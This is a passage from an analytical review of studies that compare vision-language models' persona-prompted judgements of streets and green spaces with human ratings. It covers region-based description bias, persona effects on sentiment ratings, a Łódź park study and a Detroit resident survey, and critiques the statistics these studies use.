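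The formula also mixes preference for the observer's own region with general cheerfulness. A prompt that makes a model's descriptions of every street in the world more cheerful will have a positive index even if the descriptions don't favour its own region. This could explain much of the difference between the regions in the table, but probably not the general tendency. If cheerfulness were the only cause, the seven indices would roughly cancel out, because prompts that produced more cheerful descriptions than the rest would be offset by those that produced less cheerful ones. They average about 0.09, which leaves a slight preference for the observer's own region.

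The index is also sensitive to the prompt's wording. In a test with GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the imagined observer with a request to describe how people in a region's cultural contexts may see the scene. The regions kept much the same order by distance from neutral, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two wordings, but their order by own-region preference changed much more (0.21).

Even under the neutral prompt, which named no observer, the models described some parts of the world somewhat more positively than others. Average sentiment was 0.97 for Australia and New Zealand, 0.80 for Western Africa and 0.77 for the Caribbean. The scores did not consistently favour rich regions over poor ones, since the Pacific islands came second and Middle Africa scored about the same as Northern Europe. The models disagreed most about the lowest-scoring regions, with averages for the Caribbean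 ranging from 0.51 to 0.97. The photographs differed between regions, so some of these gaps may reflect what was in the pictures.

### Against human descriptions of Britain

Geograph is a website where volunteers post photographs of places across Britain and Ireland, with written descriptions. Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 entries whose text described the visible scene, limited the number from any one contributor, and had the models describe the same photographs.

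Giving the models a local persona, by telling them that the observer came from the United Kingdom, reduced the distance between their descriptions and the volunteers' by only 0.005 to 0.016, or at most about 3%. The remaining distance was between 0.518 and 0.525.

The human texts also differed from one another much more than the models' texts did, and they were far less positive. The table compares the human texts with the models' neutral descriptions.

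| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the centre of the group's texts | 0.734 | 0.391–0.418 |
| Different two-word sequences, as a share of all two-word sequences | 0.686 | 0.337–0.392 |
| Average sentiment | 0.387 | 0.823–0.975 |

Part of the difference in variety comes from the task. Each model wrote paragraphs of 55 to 75 words to the same instructions, and the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word. The volunteers chose their own length, style and subject. Giving people the same instructions as the models would make the comparison fairer. The gap in sentiment is harder to explain this way, because the researchers did not ask the models for positive descriptions. A planner who read only the models' descriptions would get a more favourable impression of British streets than the volunteers gave.

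### Flattened differences between groups

In their last test, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the models reproduce the differences between groups of real people. The human scores come from SPECS, the five-country survey by Quintana and colleagues. They classed 81.7% of the cases as flattened, meaning that the groups of people differed but the model gave the same answer for both. In 2.2% of cases the model's answers differed in the same direction as people's, and in another 2.2% they differed in the opposite direction. The remaining 14% or so were mixed.

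When the model's answers clearly differed between two groups, the difference was as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one, which at face value is a serious failure.

But the paper doesn't establish that the models were told which group they were answering for. The prompt templates in its supplement have a slot for a region but none for gender or age. If the models received only those prompts, they had no basis for answering differently for women and men. The test itself would then produce the flattening, and the 81.7% would not measure what the models know about either group. The mixed cases, though, suggest that the answers did sometimes vary by group. The researchers may have used prompts they did not print, or the variation may come from something else, such as small differences between runs.

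The first version of the study used 90 pairs of streets for each of three contrasts: gender, age and country. The models reversed the human order in 2% to 11% of the gender and age cases and in 23% to 40% of the country cases, and never reproduced it in more than 7.4%. By that version's formulas, every case should count as a reversal or a reproduction, so the two rates should add up to 100%. They fall far short, which suggests that most cases were ties and that the researchers counted them as neither. Country is the only one of the three traits that fits in the region slot, and the models' answers differed most often for country. One would expect this if the prompts never mentioned gender or age, though it isn't proof.

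The researchers concluded from the low reversal rates that gender and age differences were easier for the models to approximate, but a model that gives everyone the same answer will also have a low reversal rate.

Some of the human differences that the models failed to reproduce may also have been noise, since SPECS found few significant demographic gaps. To measure flattening properly, researchers would have to name the group in every prompt and test only differences that reappear in a second sample of people.

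### A Western default, or more colourful prompts

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the neutral prompt already carries a Western viewpoint. This resembles the safety study, where the neutral answers were closest overall to those for a white, male, middle-aged observer. But the distances could have another explanation. "Europe and Northern America" may add little to the prompt, while "Sub-Saharan Africa" or "Oceania" may lead the model to use words about markets, colour or community that it would not otherwise use. The neutral text would then be closest to the European text because the European label changes the output least, regardless of whose viewpoint the neutral text reflects.

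Research on personas gives this second reading some support. *Marked Personas* (2023) introduced a method for finding the words that distinguish a model's portrayals of one group from those of an "unmarked" group that people tend to treat as the default, in this case white people or men. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to self-descriptions that five open models wrote as people of different backgrounds. The descriptions written as Hispanic and Middle Eastern people contained more of these distinguishing words than those written as members of other racial or ethnic groups, and were less varied. Signalling the group through a surname or through an interview reduced the stereotyping.

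Chang, Qu and Li (2026) report a similar narrowing in *Metaphors We Compute By*. They asked a Gemini model for metaphors from five countries, 20 times for each concept. When they asked for Indian metaphors for death, 17 of the 20 answers compared it to a clay pot breaking. When the prompt named no country, the metaphors for time and death were closer to the American ones than to those from some of the other countries. The metaphors for success were closer to the Japanese ones, and for family there was no significant difference.

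The Oceania result fits poorly with the simple idea that the neutral prompt stands for a general Western outlook. The researchers grouped Australia and New Zealand with the Pacific islands, and most people in that region live in those two countries, so Oceania should be fairly close to the neutral prompt if the idea is right. In the first version, it was the furthest away.

But vocabulary can't fully explain the asymmetry, because the numerical scores show it too and contain no colourful words. At the least, the models' judgements differ little from their unprompted ones when the prompt specifies an observer from Europe or Northern America. Testing whether the unprompted judgements match those of real Europeans and North Americans requires ratings by people from several regions.

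The closest test of that kind suggests that models don't uniformly default to Western views. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared how six models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and five American and five Chinese raters scored 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture on a five-point scale. Across all the prompts, the models' ratings differed from the Americans' by an average of 1.37 points and from the Chinese raters' by 1.03. They were slightly closer to the Americans' on American images and much closer to the Chinese raters' on Chinese ones. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so where the two groups disagreed, their ratings tended to be closer to those of the more lenient group. Avoiding low ratings can therefore make a model look culturally closer to whichever group is more generous. Lee and colleagues picked many of the images because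 the raters disagreed about them, so the models' closer overall match with the Chinese raters may not hold elsewhere.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, found some evidence of a Western default without using personas. In their follow-up, *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, they gave ten open text models anonymous statistical profiles of real cities and asked how typical each was of what people mean by a city. Cities in Europe and Northern America ranked about ten percentage points above the global baseline, and those in Sub-Saharan Africa about ten below. Much of the gap reflects size and wealth. On the indicators other than scale, adjusting for population, built area, density and human development cut Europe's lead from 14.1 points to 4.2 and turned Northern America's lead of 10.3 into a deficit of 2.3. The models seem to rate large, developed cities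 as typical, which is not quite the same as favouring Western ones.

Text-only studies of values are divided too. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found a single Western-leaning profile when survey prompts named no country, and naming a country moved the answers towards that country's values. But Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that such measurements vary greatly with the format of the question and that models respond erratically to cultural prompts. This work makes some Western tilt in the street descriptions plausible, but the distances from neutral cannot show how large it is.

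The street descriptions and prompts were all in English. A resident of Lagos or São Paulo might write to a model in another language, and the regional differences could change with the language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that changing the prompt's language brought models' answers closer to opinion in the corresponding country. In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), which had models choose symptoms of depression, Western and Eastern personas differed more under local-language prompts in 28 of 30 conditions, although larger differences are not necessarily more accurate. Lee and colleagues found that switching between English and Chinese barely changed how well their models matched either group of raters. None of these three studies used street scenes.

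## Twenty-four personas describing the same fifty photographs

A persona might change what a model reports seeing, or only how it interprets the scene. Beneduce and colleagues' safety labels and Zhao and colleagues' descriptions do not show which. A team from the Federal University of Technology in Paraná, Brazil, and the University of Toronto had a model give a rating, a description and a reason in one answer. Da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) analysed the ratings in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*. Da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026) analysed the accompanying text in *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* and repeated the experiment with another model.

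The personas combine gender (male or female), income (low or high), politics (progressive or conservative) and personality (analytical, empathetic or pragmatic), which gives 24 profiles. Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, judged each of 50 photographs 50 times under each profile. Of the 60,000 planned attempts, 59,708 succeeded. The follow-up also tested a small version of Google's open model Gemma 4 with the same photographs and prompts.

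The photographs come from PerceptSent, a set of 5,000 that da Silva, Harrison and colleagues had used earlier in *Multimodal LLMs see sentiment* (2025). They were originally posted on Instagram or Flickr, or submitted to New York's 311 service, where residents report local problems. Five people rated each photograph, most of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 50 in the persona experiment are spread fairly evenly from negative to positive.

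The model had to answer "What is the sentiment of this image?" on a five-point scale: Negative, Slightly Negative, Neutral, Slightly Positive or Positive. This question is less specific than whether a street looks safe or wealthy. It is also about the image rather than the place, so an attractive photograph of a run-down street could reasonably get a positive rating.

The profiles are also vague. They specify "low income" without naming a country, but a low-income resident of Toronto may have little in common with one of Curitiba. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that researchers often specify too little about both the task and the population of interest.

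### Small differences in the ratings

Under a given profile, Qwen nearly always gave a photograph the same rating. The modal ratio, which is the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one, averaged 0.871, or about 44 answers in 50, and its median was 0.98, or 49 in 50. Human raters agreed with one another much less, and all five chose the same label for only 446 of the 5,000 photographs in PerceptSent.

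To compare profiles, the researchers converted the labels to numbers from −2 (Negative) to +2 (Positive).

| Trait | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Income | High −0.04, low −0.32 |
| Personality | Empathetic −0.08, analytical −0.21, pragmatic −0.25 |
| Politics | Progressive −0.13, conservative −0.23 |
| Gender | Male −0.18, female −0.18 |

Income had the largest effect, a gap of 0.28 points. A gap of that size would result if about 7 answers in 100 switched from Positive to Negative, a drop of four points each, and the rest stayed the same. Gender made no measurable difference (p = 0.67), although it had shifted the safety labels of all four models that Beneduce and colleagues tested.

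Da Silva and colleagues call the effects of income and personality "practically modest", partly because all 24 profiles together explain less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. That percentage understates the effects, because the researchers chose photographs that people had rated anywhere from negative to positive, so most of the variation was bound to come from the pictures. On a set of similar-looking streets, the ratings would vary less overall, and the same gap of 0.28 would account for a larger share of the variation.

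### Fifty photographs, not 1,200 observers

The researchers describe the 50 repetitions of each profile as separate "agents", 1,200 in all, but all 50 had the same prompt and differed only through chance in how the model picks its words. The temperature setting, which controls that chance, was 0.1, close to the minimum. When the researchers later set it to zero, repeated answers were identical character for character. High agreement within a profile therefore shows that the model's answers are repeatable, not that 50 observers independently reached the same view.

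A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little the repetitions add. If N answers come in clusters of m, and answers in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the overall average as

n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Here each photograph is a cluster of about 1,200 answers. With ρ = 0.9, the 60,000 answers are worth about 56 independent ones. Even with ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 100. A correlation near the higher value is plausible, because repetitions of the same profile on the same photograph account for at most 7% of the variation in Qwen's ratings.

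Every profile rated the same photographs, so the natural way to compare profiles is to test one difference per photograph, as Beneduce and colleagues did with cities. Da Silva and colleagues instead pooled all the answers and treated them as independent, which gave the income gap a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁷. A p-value this small is good evidence that the gap would reappear if someone ran the same prompts on the same 50 photographs again, but not that it would appear with other photographs.

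The follow-up corrects this by testing one difference per photograph. It also describes the repetitions as runs of the same configuration instead of as independent agents.

### The push towards extreme ratings

When given a persona, Qwen chose Negative or Positive in 77.8% of its answers, compared with 35.3% for people. Without a persona, and so with no income or politics in the prompt, it chose those labels in 62% to 64% of its answers. About two-thirds of the gap between Qwen and people was therefore present without a persona.

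The model without a persona used Neutral about as often as people did (24% to 26%, against 23%). It still used the two "slightly" labels much less often than people did, in roughly 10% to 14% of its answers against about 42% of theirs.

This tendency makes small persona effects hard to detect. Suppose the model's underlying score for a photograph is +1.8 under the high-income profile and +1.2 under the low-income one. If it reports anything above +1 as Positive, the two ratings will be identical. A persona therefore affects the ratings only on photographs where it changes the label, so the gap in average ratings could understate or overstate its influence.

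The researchers also tested whether a panel of personas comes closer to human judgement than the model without a persona. For each photograph, they compared the most common human label with the most common of about 1,200 persona answers, and with the most common of five answers the model gave without a persona. They scored the match with macro F1, which calculates F1 for each label and averages the results, so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

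The five answers given without a persona did better than the persona panel. With all five labels, macro F1 was 0.43 without a persona and 0.31 with one. Merging the labels into positive, neutral and negative raised the scores to 0.67 without a persona and 0.59 with one. Two versions of a positive–negative split gave 0.86 and 0.84 without a persona, and 0.81 and 0.80 with one. Most of the errors were of degree, and in the five-label test the persona panel never rated a positive photograph negative or a negative one positive.

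The sample is too small to show that personas make the ratings worse. The five-label test used only the 36 photographs on which at least three people agreed, and the margins of error on the persona scores were around 0.1, as large as most of the gaps. But the results show no sign that the 1,200 simulated observers improved on the model's default answer.

The test also could not show whether any single persona accurately represents the people it describes, because the reference is the majority view of five raters. If real low-income people disagree with that majority about some photographs, a persona that reproduced their view exactly would be marked wrong on those photographs.

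### Captions, tags and justifications

Each answer also included a one- or two-sentence objective caption, one to five tags from a fixed list of 593 (such as "Abandoned" or "Violence"), and a one-sentence justification of the rating.

A model can describe a photograph the same way under two personas but give different justifications. In an invented example, the model is shown a new apartment block and might write "A glass apartment building beside a wide pavement" under both income profiles. Its justification might be "Clean, modern and clearly well looked after" under the high-income profile and "Another building that people like me could never afford" under the low-income profile.

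To measure such differences, the researchers turned captions and justifications into embeddings and calculated their cosine similarity. This is 1 minus the cosine distance that Zhao and colleagues used, so identical texts score 1. They compared tags using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tags two answers share divided by the number of different tags across both. If one answer is tagged "Abandoned" and "Violence" and another is tagged "Abandoned" and "Debris/Destruction", they share one of three tags, so their similarity is 0.33.

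They then built a grid with the 24 profiles along both sides. Each cell holds the average similarity between texts written under two profiles about the same photograph. The cells on the diagonal compare a profile with itself, across its repetitions. The Diagonal Strength Index summarises the grid:

DSI = (D − O) / D

where D is the average of the diagonal cells and O is the average of the rest. If profiles made no difference, texts from different profiles would be as similar as repetitions of one profile, and the index would be 0. For Qwen's captions, D was 0.8928 and O was 0.8719, which gives 0.0209 / 0.8928, or 2.3%.

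| Model | Captions | Tags | Justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2.3% | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 3.7% | 25.1% | 30.0% |

In both models, the persona barely affected the captions but clearly changed the justifications for the ratings. The effect on tags fell in between, although tags were compared using Jaccard similarity and the other two using cosine similarity, so only captions and justifications are directly comparable.

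Gemma's index for justifications is twice Qwen's because its justifications vary less when the same profile is repeated, not because its personas are further apart. The paper also gives the average similarity between all the justifications of a photograph, and combining this with the index recovers D and O. Justifications from different profiles had an average similarity of about 0.56 in Qwen and 0.59 in Gemma, so Gemma's were, if anything, slightly closer together. Repetitions of the same profile averaged about 0.66 in Qwen and 0.84 in Gemma.

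In the same figures, most of the distance between Qwen's justifications for two different profiles also appears between two runs of the same profile, so comparing a single low-income justification with a single high-income one would mostly show chance variation.

### Income first, gender last

The follow-up also isolates each trait by comparing profiles that match on everything else, such as two conservative, analytical women with different incomes. Each figure below is the average similarity between repetitions of one profile minus the similarity between the two profiles, so a larger figure means the trait changed the text more.

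| Trait changed | Captions: Qwen | Captions: Gemma | Justifications: Qwen | Justifications: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Politics | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Personality | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gender | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Income changed the justifications most in both models and for all 50 photographs. The effect of gender was very small in Qwen but not quite negligible in Gemma, where it changed the justifications more than income changed the captions.

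Gender also works as a rough control. Replacing "Male" with "Female" is as small an edit to the prompt as replacing "Low income" with "High income", but it changed the justifications far less. The income effect is therefore unlikely to be just the variation that any small edit can cause.

Da Silva and colleagues checked the income result by changing only the persona's income label, with the temperature at zero. Qwen's caption stayed identical for 24 of the 50 photographs, while both models' justifications changed for every photograph. The average similarity between the two income versions was 0.96 for Qwen's captions and 0.61 for its justifications. Gemma's figures were 0.82 and 0.55.

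These measures show how much two texts differ, but not in what way, so the researchers also used a program to sort the justifications into themes such as neglect, development, tranquillity and natural beauty. Income again made the largest difference to the mix of themes, and gender the smallest. In Gemma, accidents and neglect came up more often under some low-income profiles, and peaceful scenes, nature and architecture under some high-income ones. But the program assigned no theme to 57% of Gemma's justifications, and the researchers did not test the direction of these differences, so they are only weak evidence of what the income label changes.

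### What the prompt contributes

Part of the contrast between captions and justifications comes from the prompt, which asked for a caption "written independently of your persona" and a justification "in YOUR voice". A model that follows these instructions will keep the persona out of the caption and put it in the justification. The researchers acknowledge this. A fairer test would ask for both in the persona's voice, or both independently of it.

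The captions still differed slightly despite the instruction, and slight differences can matter because even a description that avoids opinion can contain much of what a reader needs to form one. In their 2025 study, da Silva and colleagues found that language models trained on model-written descriptions predicted people's sentiment ratings better than several older image-based methods did.

The justifications may also repeat words from the persona's profile. If every answer from a low-income persona mentions rent or money, those answers will resemble one another whatever the photograph shows. Da Silva and colleagues suggest removing such words and measuring again, which would show how much of the difference comes from reading the scene differently.

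Another problem is that the model's only example of a justification was a resentful remark about protesters. The prompt's example answer rates an image Negative, tags it "Violence" and "Debris/Destruction", and describes a damaged street with rubble and broken glass. It then gives this justification: "Looks like the same mess they always leave after those marches downtown."

Every profile got the same example, so it can't produce differences between profiles by itself, but it could enlarge them. Language models tend to imitate the examples in a prompt, and in this one the justification is a political grievance. A conservative persona can adopt its tone directly, while a progressive one may call for a different target or tone. Without the remark about marches, the politics label might have changed the justifications less. Rerunning the experiment with a neutral example, such as one about a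 quiet park, would test this.

The example may also have encouraged extreme ratings, since the only label it illustrates is Negative. But the prompt without a persona included the same example, so it can't explain why personas produced more extreme ratings than the plain model did. Other differences in wording might explain this. The persona prompt included "You are NOT an AI" and an instruction not to break character, and the version printed in the follow-up added "Do not apologize for your views". The prompt without a persona specified "an impartial image annotator" who evaluates each image objectively. The persona prompt therefore invites strong opinions that the other prompt discourages, and the extra extreme ratings may be due more to these instructions than to any of the four traits. Testing a prompt with the same rules but no traits would separate the two effects.

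### The same score for different reasons

Testing only a model's ratings can miss the effect of the observer's politics. Qwen's average ratings under the progressive and conservative profiles differed by 0.10 on a scale with a range of four points, a difference da Silva and colleagues call negligible. But in the justifications, politics had the second-largest effect of the four traits, not far behind income.

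As with the safety keywords, some of the difference in reasons follows from differences in the ratings. The comparisons don't show how much, because they mix answers with the same rating and answers with different ones. Differences in ratings are unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen's justifications were more alike for every one of the 50 photographs when the political label was the same. Changed ratings could account for that only if a great many of them had cancelled out in the average rating.

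An average score leaves out the reasons for each rating, which matter when people act on them. Suppose a city asks a model to rate a run-down shopping street, and it answers Slightly Negative under two different personas. One justification mentions litter and disorder, which suggests more cleaning and policing. The other mentions closed shops and a lack of investment, which suggests a grant for traders.

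## Parks and informal green space in Łódź

In a paper posted in December 2025, a Polish and Finnish team compared models' judgements of green spaces in Łódź, a large city in central Poland, with those of residents. The residents knew the places first-hand, while most people whose ratings appear in the studies above knew the places only from photographs. The team used interviews with 407 residents in their homes. They identified green spaces, called each one attractive or unattractive, and gave up to three reasons. They named 254 formal spaces, meaning parks and other managed sites, and 108 informal ones, such as meadows and wasteland.

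The team then showed ten street-view panoramas of each place to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, three commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. The prompt defined an attractive place as one where the respondent would be eager to spend time. Each model judged every place twice, once with a generic prompt to answer as a citizen of Łódź and once with a personalised prompt that added the resident's gender, age, education, employment status and number of children.

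### A default in favour of parks

The models agreed with residents on 85% to 92% of the formal spaces that residents liked and 72% to 88% of the informal spaces that residents disliked. The models agreed with residents on only 14% to 25% of the formal spaces that residents disliked and 17% to 36% of the informal spaces that residents liked.

The same figures show how often each model called a place attractive. These are the shares under the generic prompt:

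| Model | Formal, residents liked | Formal, residents disliked | Informal, residents liked | Informal, residents disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 75% | 19% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 86% | 36% | 26% |

The models' answers depended far more on the type of space than on whether residents liked it. GPT-4o rated as attractive 19% of the informal spaces that residents liked and 17% of those they disliked, so its answers barely distinguished the two groups. All three models distinguished liked from disliked spaces slightly better than this in parks, informal spaces or both, but each mostly judged parks favourably and informal spaces unfavourably.

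A rule that called every formal space attractive and every informal one unattractive, without using the photographs, would have matched residents' judgements more often than the models did. The percentages imply that residents liked 210 of the 254 formal spaces and 36 of the 108 informal ones, so the rule would have matched them in 282 of 362 cases, or 78%, compared with about 71% to 74% for the models. The models had the harder task of inferring the type of space from photographs, but a city already knows which of its green spaces are parks.

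Residents, like GPT-4o, preferred parks to informal green space. They liked 83% of the formal spaces they named and 33% of the informal ones, while GPT-4o called 88% of the formal spaces and 18% of the informal ones attractive. The model exaggerated the residents' preference, mainly by calling too few informal spaces attractive. These percentages cover only the places that residents chose to name.

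Pietrzyk-Kaszyńska, Czepkiewicz and Kronenberg (2017) surveyed 1,640 people in Kraków, Łódź and Poznań for *Eliciting non-monetary values of formal and informal urban green spaces* and found that they valued green spaces for a wide range of reasons, many of them cultural. Luo, Naghibi and colleagues studied residents of deprived neighbourhoods, where informal land can supplement designed parks, in *Cultural ecosystem services of informal green spaces*. A model that gives informal land lower scores may undervalue some of the green space these residents have.

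The Łódź team suggests that the models learned their preference from online images, which show well-kept parks far more often than wasteland. The team did not test this, but chatbots also tend to produce conventional scenery when asked for pictures of nature. Wartmann and Cary (2026), in *Digital nature in the AI era*, asked four chatbots what rewilding looks like in Scotland and in England, and compared the results with 4,667 images from nine British rewilding organisations. Both sets favoured conventionally attractive nature. The University of Aberdeen's summary of the study, *AI's wild take on rewilding*, lists decay, disturbance and death among the things missing from both sets.

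This support is limited and indirect, because the chatbots made only eight pictures and generating an image is a different task from rating one. The organisations' photographs also suggest that the taste comes partly from people. Wartmann and Cary cite research in which people became more accepting of dead wood in forests once they understood its value to fungi and insects.

### The reasons behind the ratings

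Residents often mentioned safety, particularly when explaining why they disliked a place. The models almost never did, even though the prompt required them to list three good and three bad points about every space. They wrote mostly about nature, paths, facilities and appearance, probably more because the question was about attractiveness than because they were unable to discuss safety. The models that Beneduce and colleagues tested readily mentioned isolation and poor lighting when asked whether a street was safe.

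Safety may also help explain why the models approved of so many parks that residents disliked. Residents mentioned safety particularly often for formal spaces, where a model judging by appearance could miss the problem because the lawns were neat and the paths were good.

The example answer in the prompt may have encouraged this focus. Its positive points included "lush greenery", "well-maintained paths" and "open views", which are the kinds of reason the models used most. But its negative points included poor lighting, so the example can't fully explain why safety was missing.

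The models and residents also gave different reasons for liking places. For informal spaces that residents liked, the models focused on appearance, while residents more often mentioned somewhere to exercise or play. A patch of rough ground with a worn football pitch might be useful to local teenagers but look unremarkable in a photograph.

The researchers also checked whether a model gave the same type of reason as the resident. When residents mentioned nature as a reason for liking a formal space, Claude mentioned it too in 85% to 87% of cases. These figures measure only recall, so a model that gave nature as a reason for liking every formal space would score 100%.

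### What street-view images leave out

Some of the reasons the team collected are hard or impossible to see in a street-view image, such as people drinking alcohol, rats, a former cemetery, and being close to home or church. Residents know about these things from living nearby.

The images also show the edge of a park better than its interior, because street-view cameras mostly follow roads and other public routes. Zhao and Lin (2024) identify incomplete street-view coverage of green spaces as a problem for this kind of research. An object-counting program found an average of about ten vehicles in the Łódź images, but fewer than three people and fewer than three benches or other pieces of furniture. Each place had only ten panoramas, whatever its size. The researchers chose the images for large parks by hand to capture the main features, but the images still missed many areas.

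The low agreement on informal spaces may partly reflect missing information rather than biased taste. A resident who likes a meadow may be thinking of the path through the middle, while the image given to the model shows a hedge and a row of parked cars. Having people judge the same images as the model is one way to separate missing information from a difference in taste.

### The earlier Helsinki study

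Four of the six Łódź researchers had already made that kind of comparison in Helsinki, using streets across the whole city instead of green spaces. In *Urban Visual Appeal According to ChatGPT*, Malekzadeh, Willberg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and 24 people rate 1,967 street-view panoramas from 1 to 7 for visual appeal. The 24 people were mainly university students and staff, and 13 of them lived in the city.

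GPT-4 rated green suburbs higher than people did and the dense city centre lower. Missing information is a weaker explanation here because GPT-4 and the human raters saw the same images. Residents could also draw on memories of a place, but GPT-4 differed from non-residents in the same way, though less markedly.

GPT-4 favoured greenery in Helsinki, while the later models rejected most of the meadows and wasteland in Łódź. A preference for greenery that looks cared for could explain both results. The Helsinki study cannot confirm this because it did not compare tended and untended greenery, and it used an older model and a different question.

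The highest correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's was 0.54, so one set of ratings accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. The researchers nevertheless describe a "strong alignment" between the two. They also found no significant difference between the two distributions of ratings, but this adds little evidence of alignment because they had already subtracted each rater's average score, and each prompt's, which set all the averages to zero.

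The study also included an early test of specifying the observer, with separate prompts for a resident and a non-resident. The researchers used Moran's I to measure how similar the ratings of nearby places were. It is close to 0 when there is no geographical pattern and rises towards 1 as similar ratings cluster.

| Ratings | Resident | Non-resident |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, no criteria | 0.19 | 0.16 |
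| GPT-4, physical features | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4, physical features, design qualities and subjective reaction | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Human non-residents' ratings were more clustered than residents'. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that residents draw on personal experience of particular places, while outsiders apply more general standards. GPT-4's ratings differed slightly in the opposite direction under all three versions of the prompt. Each human group had only about a dozen people, so the difference between them may not hold more widely.

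### Adding the resident's profile

In Łódź, the personalised prompt barely changed how often the models agreed with residents. The largest change was in Gemini's agreement on formal spaces that residents liked, which fell from 89.5% to 84.8%. In most other cases the difference was less than two percentage points.

Agreement figures like these can hide larger effects that cancel out. In an invented example, residents like 20 parks, ten named by young men and ten by older women. Under the generic prompt, the model calls the men's parks unattractive and the women's attractive. Adding the profiles reverses all 20 answers. The model still agrees with residents about ten parks, but they are now the men's ten instead of the women's.

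The comparison in the paper's supplement largely rules out anything that large. In every category, each model gave the same answer under both prompts for at least 94% of places. That works out to roughly 5 changed answers for GPT-4o, 6 for Claude and 15 for Gemini, out of about 360 each. Some of those changes may be chance variation between runs.

The supplement does not break the results down by gender, age or any other trait, so readers cannot check whether Gemini's 15 changed answers were spread evenly or came mainly from one group, such as pensioners. Because the only options were attractive and unattractive, the results also omit any shift too small to change the answer.

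Stable answers do not show that the models served every group equally well, because the same answer suits both parents and students only if they agree about a park. Checking whether they agree would require data on each group's views.

The researchers think the models relied mainly on the images and made little use of the social details. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026), a study of disability personas, offers some support. Describing blurred vision in the prompt did not change how well any of 14 models recognised what was in a photograph, whereas blurring the photograph made them worse, as it does people. The models could still estimate how blur affects people. Similarly, a model might contain the information that many older people need benches but not use it when judging a park as a 75-year-old. Recognising objects is different from judging how appealing a place is, however, so Chen's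 result does not settle what happened in Łódź. The small effect of the social details resembles the one that da Silva and colleagues found in Qwen's ratings of urban photographs.

The profile also left out disability, income, dog ownership and how long the person had lived nearby, all of which could affect whether someone enjoys a park. It gave only the number of children, not their ages, although a parent of a toddler may want very different things from a green space than a parent of adult children.

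In *Measuring the psychological restorative quality of urban spaces*, Ma and Kwan (2026) specified even less about the observer, calling them only "a resident". They asked six models, including Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick, how well places in Shenzhen, China, would help people recover from mental fatigue, again using images from points along the road network. To guide the models, they supplied ratings of similar scenes from 122 residents aged 19 to 43, with an average age of 25. Those examples could bring the models closer to the views of young adults, but they include no ratings from children or retired people.

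## Models compared with residents in Detroit and Montréal

Residents of Łódź knew things about their parks that street-view images don't show, which could partly explain why the models' judgements matched theirs poorly. In *Nationally Representative, Locally Misaligned*, Bollen, Higton and Sands (2025) reduced this advantage by showing Detroit residents the same photographs as the models, taken in randomly selected parts of the city. They also showed the photographs to a national sample of Americans to test whether the models' judgements were closer to those of local people or those of the country as a whole.

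### The Detroit experiment

The 85 photographs come from Mapillary, an open platform for street-level images to which Detroit's city government contributes. According to Mapillary's *Detroit* (2024), a grant won in 2018 paid for a camera van, and city employees share the images to document the condition of roads and buildings. A city with an archive like this could easily have a model rate all its streets.

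The national sample was 800 people from Prolific, a paid online survey panel, who each rated three photographs. About 2,430 Detroit residents each rated one photograph as part of a regular survey of the city. Each sample supplied about 28 ratings per photograph. After weighting, 75% of the Detroit sample was Black, 77% had lived in the city for more than 20 years, and 43% had a household income below $30,000, according to the Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *DMACS Wave 20 Toplines* (2024).

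Residents rated on scales from 1 to 10 how wealthy the people in the neighbourhood were, how disorderly it was, and how safe they would feel walking there by day and after dark. Five models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4) answered each question 30 times per photograph. GPT-4o matched residents best. The table shows how its average ratings correlated with those of each sample.

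| Quality | National sample | Detroit residents |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Safety, day and night | 0.80–0.83 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Disorder | 0.80–0.83 | 0.16 |

With only 85 photographs, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.61 to 0.82 for the correlation of 0.73 and about 0.75 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.83, so the wealth gap could be partly chance. The disorder gap is far too large to be explained by chance. A correlation of 0.16 is barely distinguishable from zero, which means that GPT-4o's ratings barely predict which streets Detroiters found untidy.

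Gemini and Llama followed the same pattern, mostly with weaker correlations. GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. Bollen and colleagues doubt that later models will do much better, because survey data from hard-to-reach groups are scarce and companies have little commercial reason to collect them. Their concern is reasonable, but a comparison of two models from one company is weak evidence for a forecast, and all five models are now well out of date.

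### Right order, wrong ratings

A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still be poorly calibrated. If people rate the wealth of three streets at 4, 5 and 6 and a model rates them at 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, but each of the model's ratings is one point too low.

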